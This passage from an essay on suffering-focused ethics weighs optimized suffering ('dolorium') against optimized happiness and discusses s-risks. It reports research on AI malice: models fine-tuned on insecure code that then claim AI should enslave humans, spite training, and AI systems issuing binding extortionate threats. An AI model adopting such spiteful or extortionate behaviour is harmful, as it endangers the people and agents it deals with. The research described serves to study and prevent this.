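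This would be hard to do with a language model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* notes that these models seem to absorb ideas about human values from their training text, which presumably includes a great deal about what people fear most. However, knowing what torture is does not give a system a reason to cause it. Developers could still follow part of Yudkowsky's advice by keeping rankings of the worst outcomes out of the signals they use to train a model's goals.

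### Making dolorium as a threat

Keeping such rankings out of a system's goals would also protect it from extortion. A system that tries to maximize V has a worst outcome, and an opponent who knows that outcome can threaten to bring it about. Sotala and Gloor suggest that civilizations might create optimized suffering to extort agents that want suffering reduced. The extortionist doesn't need to enjoy suffering or even care about it.

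Efficiency would matter a great deal to an extortionist because, if the victim cares about the total amount of suffering, dolorium is the most threatening thing anyone could make with a given supply of energy. A successful threat would produce no dolorium, but if the victim refused, the extortionist might carry out the threat, perhaps to make the next one credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page includes work on the possibility that advanced AI systems could make binding commitments that humans can't. A system that had bound itself to carry out a threat might do so even when it had nothing left to gain.

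Protecting against sign errors can conflict with protecting against threats. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on fallback goals, which are simple, less ambitious goals that take over if a system's main goal fails a safety check. But if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, and there were several superintelligent systems, the others would have a reason to create suffering to control the one trying to reduce it.

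One possible defence is a surrogate goal, which makes an agent want to avoid something harmless so that opponents threaten that instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar one, his decoy. The Center now studies a broader class of methods called safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that every party is better off, whatever their original strategies. Its researchers caution that AI systems won't necessarily adopt them.

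### Sadism, revenge and spite

Hardly anyone, though, wants suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor accept much of this objection, writing that "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly", and cite West's argument that people are generally lazy rather than evil. Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and they might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This is a good reason to expect dolorium to be rare, because a business that causes suffering as a by-product has no interest in producing more of it per joule.

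However, Sotala and Gloor's own examples show that the first part of the objection is too strong. Romans watched gladiators fight for entertainment, and one of the two killers at Columbine High School wrote at length about wanting to torture people. Advanced technology might let a few such people cause far more harm. Sotala and Gloor imagine the creators of the first superintelligent system telling it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. If one person in ten million filled their share with dolorium, that would be 800 people out of eight billion. If the shares were equal, the future would contain at least a ten-millionth of the greatest possible suffering, a tenth of what Tomasik assumed for the default future.

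The desire for revenge is much more common than sadism, and many people consider it just. Sotala and Gloor mention the possibility of keeping criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have believed that eternal torture is a just punishment for most of humanity. *What is malevolence?* links vengefulness to retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and warns that people with malevolent traits can also have moral convictions.

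Sadists and avengers would probably be inefficient producers of dolorium. An avenger wants a particular person to suffer, so trillions of anonymous circuits in pain wouldn't satisfy them. Many sadists would presumably want a victim who could plead or scream, which the most efficient designs might not be able to do. Either could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but they would use much of the energy on parts of the victim's mind and surroundings that weren't needed to produce pain.

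Spite could lead more directly to dolorium. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* defines spite as a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, and vengefulness as spite towards agents that a system believes have wronged it. A spiteful system whose rival was a utilitarian would want to produce as much suffering as its resources allowed, because the rival would hate it.

### Looking for malice in language models

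Taylor wrote the agenda in 2024 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which wanted to identify traits that would make AI systems more likely to cause s-risks. Besides spite and vengefulness, she listed "punitiveness", a tendency to punish wrongdoers out of proportion, and a tendency to make large threats. The Center planned to measure these traits mainly by observing how models behave. In one project, a researcher trained a model to be spiteful in simple games based on the prisoner's dilemma and tested whether it became spiteful elsewhere. Nobody can safely recreate a conflict between two superintelligent systems, so Taylor proposed checking how well each measurement predicts behavior across the situations researchers can test.

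The Center on Long-Term Risk has since replaced this agenda with its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), which shifts the focus from measuring harmful traits to understanding how they develop and how to steer them. The Center also now pays more attention to systems that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict, including out of sadism. A "persona" is a group of traits that tend to occur together, and the Center's researchers think that training a model to show one of these traits can bring out the others.

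They base this partly on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way becomes malicious in many others. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues, some of them from the Center, trained models to write insecure computer code. The models' answers then included claims that AI should enslave humans and malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and were misaligned in up to 50% of cases. In a 2025 study, training GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture had a milder effect, with about 16% of answers misaligned.

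The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) calls malicious personas especially concerning for s-risks. The experiments give some support to Yudkowsky's worry about nearby designs, since a small amount of training made a helpful model hostile without anyone reversing a sign. But the models behaved badly only some of the time, and announcing that humans should be slaves is very different from working out how to produce the most suffering per joule. The Center's researchers acknowledge that superintelligent systems might not have anything like human personas. They are betting that the first powerful systems will resemble today's closely enough for some of the lessons to carry over.

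The Center has also investigated whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games, one player's gain is always another's loss, so a model could learn to value its opponent's losses for their own sake. The Center had not published the results when it wrote its 2025 review. It has had more success with inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct a model to show an unwanted trait during training and then remove the instruction. The model is less likely to show the trait afterwards, and the method reduces emergent misalignment. However, later work at the Center found that prompts similar to the original instruction can still bring the trait back.

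## Would any amount of hedonium make up for dolorium?

In his Reducing Suffering essay on whether happiness and suffering are symmetric, Tomasik tests how much priority people give to preventing suffering. You are alone in a room with a button that, if pressed, creates one mind in torture and two in bliss. You can do nothing afterwards to help the tortured one. If you don't press the button, nothing happens. Tomasik stipulates that the bliss roughly matches the torture, which sets aside the question of whether H equals D. If they are equal, a button that makes one joule's worth of dolorium and two joules' worth of hedonium poses much the same choice.

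A classical utilitarian presses the button, because two units of pleasure minus one of pain leaves a surplus of one. For a weak negative utilitarian who multiplies pain by a weight *w*, the result is worth 2 − *w*. Someone with a weight of 1.5 would still press, while someone with a weight of 10 would refuse but would press a button that created eleven blissful minds. A lexical negative utilitarian would refuse even if the button created a billion blissful minds, provided that they count torture among the kinds of suffering that happiness can't outweigh. That condition matters because the most efficient dolorium might consist of huge numbers of mild pains, and a lexical view that covered only agony could then allow enough hedonium to make up for it.

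Tomasik finds it obvious that nobody should press, and suspects that at least half of people would agree. Some might refuse only because they can't picture bliss as strong as torture, so he suggests a milder case in which one person is terrified during an interrogation and two others kiss after a long separation. He admits the terror is probably still the stronger feeling. Others might think it unfair that one mind suffers while two enjoy themselves. More people might press if a single mind had an hour of torture and then two hours of bliss, but Tomasik thinks this changes little, because during the first hour the mind would still want not to exist.

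The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), gives other explanations for such intuitions. People might think that creating happy lives has no value, even though making existing people happier does. They might also care most about whoever is worst off. To test for the second motive, Ord imagines a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather give the happiness is at least partly concerned with the worst off. The button case doesn't distinguish between these motives, because the tortured mind is also the worst off and the happy minds are all new.

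### The case for refusing

A mind in agony needs help, but nobody needs help when a happy mind fails to exist. In his reply to Shulman for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding compares failing to create unneeded happiness to a victimless "crime". One could answer that the blissful minds would be glad to exist. Tomasik replies that paperclip maximizers would be glad of a universe full of paperclips, and he doesn't find it urgent to provide one. He concedes that his own concern with suffering is also a prejudice, but says it feels more right to him.

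Failing to create happiness has no victim, which is a reason to think that creating happiness is less urgent than preventing pain, but it doesn't establish that happiness can never outweigh pain once both exist. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022) separates these questions by pointing out that more happiness could be good and still be unable to outweigh intense suffering. Someone with this view would gladly make hedonium on its own but refuse to make any that came with dolorium.

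Another argument is that some sufferers would accept no compensation. Under extreme torture, a person might give up all future pleasure to make the pain stop. The same person might have accepted torture in exchange for later pleasure beforehand, or might defend the trade afterward, but Tomasik notes that people easily forget how bad their pain was. He also cites Dax Cowart, who suffered so badly that he still thought, looking back, that death would have been better. Vinding uses the same point against Shulman's suggestion that great pains and greater pleasures could be "satisfying on balance", since some of the minds or moments included in the balance would reject it.

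Tomasik acknowledges the opposite case, in which someone in extreme bliss would accept an eternity of suffering to prolong the bliss. He sees no impartial way to choose between the two and sides with the sufferer. The argument therefore explains his view better than it supports it. It's also hard to apply to dolorium, because the minds that produce suffering most efficiently might be too simple to reject a deal.

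### People who accept pain for pleasure

Ord's main objection is that people often willingly trade suffering for happiness. They go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food, and sprint for a bus to get to the theater. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, measured by their effect on each person's wellbeing. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would value this trade at 10 − 50 = −40 and have to call it bad, even though everyone gains from it.

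In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), Vinding replies that many of Ord's examples also reduce suffering, since exercise prevents ill health and good food relieves cravings. Vinding also argues that classical utilitarianism can override people's choices too. If everyone refused to accept 5 units of intense suffering in exchange for 10 units of pleasure, the theory would still favor the trade. However, this second argument needs a way to measure pleasure and pain that doesn't depend on what people would accept. Otherwise, their refusal might only show that someone had counted the units wrongly.

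Ord thinks weak negative utilitarians lack such a measure. If they measure pleasure and pain by moral importance, equal amounts matter equally by definition, which makes them classical utilitarians. If they measure by contribution to wellbeing, they must oppose trades that benefit everyone. Vinding suggests measuring by felt intensity instead. Pain might reduce a person's wellbeing more than equally intense pleasure increases it, so refusing the trade could be in that person's interest. This makes weak negative utilitarianism coherent if pleasure and pain share a scale of intensity. Classical utilitarians also need some common scale, so the lack of one would be a problem for both views.

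Ord's examples also differ from the choice between hedonium and dolorium because the person who suffers is the one who benefits, as when someone runs for the bus to see a play. A mind in dolorium gets nothing from hedonium elsewhere, so respect for people's own trade-offs can't justify making it suffer for another's pleasure. A classical utilitarian needs the further claim that gains to some can make up for losses to others, which many people doubt when they refuse to press the button.

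### From agony to a pinprick

Lexical views face a different problem. Ord imagines a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. Suppose the series has a hundred steps and no step up makes the pain more than twice as bad. The agony is then at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as bad as the pinprick, and a million people in agony are at most about 10³⁶ times as bad. If a happy year can make up for one pinprick, some finite amount of happiness can make up for all that agony, as long as the value of extra happiness doesn't level off.

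Vinding objects that this calculation assumes badness can be represented with ordinary numbers and added up, which a lexical view denies. Defenders of a lexical view can say that no number of pinpricks is as bad as agony without calling the agony "infinitely" worse or naming a sharp threshold.

He is right about the numbers, but the series is a problem for the lexical view even without them. Suppose at each step that, for any number of people in pain, some larger number in slightly milder pain would be worse. Then enough pinpricks would be worse than the agony. Someone with a lexical view has to reject one of the steps or deny that the comparisons carry over across steps. They might say the boundary is vague, like the one between being bald and having hair. That makes the threshold less strange, but it doesn't explain why the number of people stops mattering somewhere near it.

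### Letting the sufferer set the threshold

Tomasik uses consent to set the threshold. He imagines someone who, during a painful experience that will earn a later reward, can press "Continue" or "Stop". Later happiness can outweigh the pain if they would press "Continue" at every moment, but not if they would press "Stop" at any point. This allows for the trades people are still willing to make while in pain, and gives a reason for where the threshold falls.

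However, the rule could reject paradise because of a pinprick, since somebody who got nothing in return for the pinprick would press "Stop". Tomasik suggests asking what the person would choose if all the world's pleasures and pains lay in their own future. He admits that this isn't quite coherent, because no single brain could have the experiences of every kind of creature. Some people might also refuse the pinprick because they didn't care about paradise.

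Elliot Olds suggested adding a "reset" option, which would return the sufferer's brain to its state before they accepted the deal. They would escape the pain immediately but then make the same choice again. Choosing to reset rather than cease to exist would mean endorsing the deal even during the torture. Tomasik expects he would choose nonexistence because he wouldn't want the torture to happen again.

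The rule can be reversed to approve any trade that someone in extreme bliss would accept. Tomasik rejects that version because it conflicts with his intuitions, so consent alone doesn't explain why suffering should have priority. The rule also can't be applied to minds too simple to weigh a future reward against present pain.

### What a ten-to-one trade would reveal

Shulman's test classifies utilitarians by how much hedonium they would demand to make up for dolorium. If a joule's worth of dolorium produces D units of pain and a joule's worth of hedonium produces H units of pleasure, someone who gives pain *w* times the weight of pleasure would demand *w* × D / H joules' worth of hedonium for each joule's worth of dolorium.

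| Weight given to pain (*w*) | Believed ratio of D to H | Joules of hedonium demanded per joule of dolorium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Someone who demands ten joules of hedonium to make up for one joule of dolorium may weigh pain ten times as heavily as pleasure, or may be a classical utilitarian who thinks dolorium is ten times as efficient as hedonium. Someone who demands only one joule may be a classical utilitarian who thinks the two are equally efficient, or may weigh pain tenfold but think it takes ten times as much energy to produce. Knutsson doubts that the test is useful because the answers mix values with factual beliefs.

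Knutsson grants that Shulman may have wanted to classify people rather than moral theories. Even for that purpose, Knutsson prefers familiar choices, such as whether to relieve one person's daylong torture or add some pleasurable days to the ends of several lives.

Benthamite, who posts videos about effective altruism, proposes a similar test to answer Ord's worry about units. One unit of happiness is what the happiest possible brain made from a given number of particles would feel, and one unit of suffering is what the worst-off possible brain made from the same number would feel. By definition, then, happiness and suffering are equally efficient per particle. But if the second brain's pain were ten times as intense as the first one's pleasure, a classical utilitarian who weighed equal intensities equally would look like a negative utilitarian in these units.

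### Judging the future

The same ratio applies to a future that might contain either material. If each would use the same amount of energy and nothing else mattered, that future would be good in expectation only if hedonium were more than *w* × D / H times as likely as dolorium.

Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, claims that dolorium made with 100 joules would be "far larger in absolute moral expected value" than hedonium made with the same energy. He says he weighs happiness against suffering much as people who expect a very good future do, so he seems to disagree with them mainly about how much suffering is possible or likely. As evidence, he cites the capacities of humans and other animals, the tendency of corporations to care more about losses than gains, and his guesses about planets optimized for each purpose. He thinks people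 are more likely to make hedonium but that dolorium could be more useful, for instance as a threat. Overall, he puts the expected value of the far future close to zero.

One reader asked Anthis why he didn't start by assuming that hedonium and dolorium were equal, and found the usual evolutionary explanations only partly convincing. The question seems fair, because animals and corporations are weak evidence about hardware designed from scratch. Another reader asked whether one could choose units that made hedonium as good as dolorium is bad. That wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthis compares what the same energy can produce, and changing the units wouldn't change the materials.

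Giving suffering strong priority doesn't always make the future look bad. In Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias*, Tomasik finds it plausible that space colonization would produce 10 or perhaps 100 times as much expected happiness as suffering. At 100 to 1, someone who weighed suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would still expect more good than harm, but not someone who weighed it a thousand times as heavily. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness could compensate for the worst suffering.

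*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West, 2017) bases its optimism on the idea that people are lazy rather than evil. If technology makes a solution without suffering the easiest one, people will tend to adopt it. Trucks replaced mules on farms, and machines could replace slaves in cocoa production. People will also make small sacrifices to reduce cruelty. Some consumers pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, but no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with it.

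Readers of West's post questioned whether the easiest solutions would stay free of suffering. Someone who wanted a realistic historical game might fill it with conscious characters, and suffering might help motivate digital workers. Tomasik raised the separate problem that replacing conscious beings with unconscious machines removes happiness as well as suffering. West's argument is a reason to expect little dolorium, but not to expect much hedonium. West also says the argument doesn't refute concerns about s-risks.

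*Pessimism about the future* (2022) argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism if no amount of good can compensate for agonizing torture. It still concludes that pessimists may want to protect sentient life on Earth, though for different reasons from optimists. One possible reason, suggested by a reader of West's post, is that wild animals would go on suffering without humans, who might someday be able to help them.

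### When the expected value has no answer

These judgments depend on multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability, so an extreme outcome can dominate the result even if it is very unlikely. The result can also be undefined, as in the Pasadena game, where a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The outcome is worth 2 if this takes one toss, −2 if it takes two, 8/3 if it takes three, −4 if it takes four, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the products gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order of addition.

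In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our own prospects may have the same defect. In his model, life spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe keeps a disaster in one from reaching the others. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and life in them may be good or bad on average. Enormous futures are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly with size that the expected good and the expected harm are both infinite. If this model has any chance of being right, the overall expected value is undefined. Someone who ranked actions only by expected value then couldn't determine whether saving a child was better than doing nothing.

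Knowing H and D would solve this only if the energy available also had a known limit, which would make the expected value finite. Wilkinson thinks we don't know enough to rule out unlimited growth.

One way out is to give each additional unit of value less influence as the total becomes more extreme. Wilkinson shows that this can make options comparable again, but it abandons the principle that equal changes in value count equally. The best reply for someone who wants to keep that principle is what he calls Invariant Value Theory. It removes equally probable slices from the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, calculates the expected value of the rest, and then makes the slices ever thinner. If the results approach a finite number, that number is the option's value. To compare two options, Wilkinson applies the same method to the differences between their outcomes, matching worst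 with worst and best with best, and by this comparison saving the child is better.

One drawback of the theory is that it can reverse the ranking of two options when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Wilkinson defends cutting equal slices from both ends, which may also seem arbitrary, on the grounds that no other order of adding up the outcomes always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its center.

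A larger problem is that remote, extreme outcomes gain even more influence. If good possible futures outweigh bad ones, a tiny increase in humanity's chance of survival matters more than any finite benefit to people alive now. If the bad ones outweigh the good, a lower chance of survival is better under the theory. Giving pain extra weight makes the bad outcomes count for more, so it could lead to that conclusion. In either case, the theory implies that it is better to make later lives more likely to be good if humanity survives.
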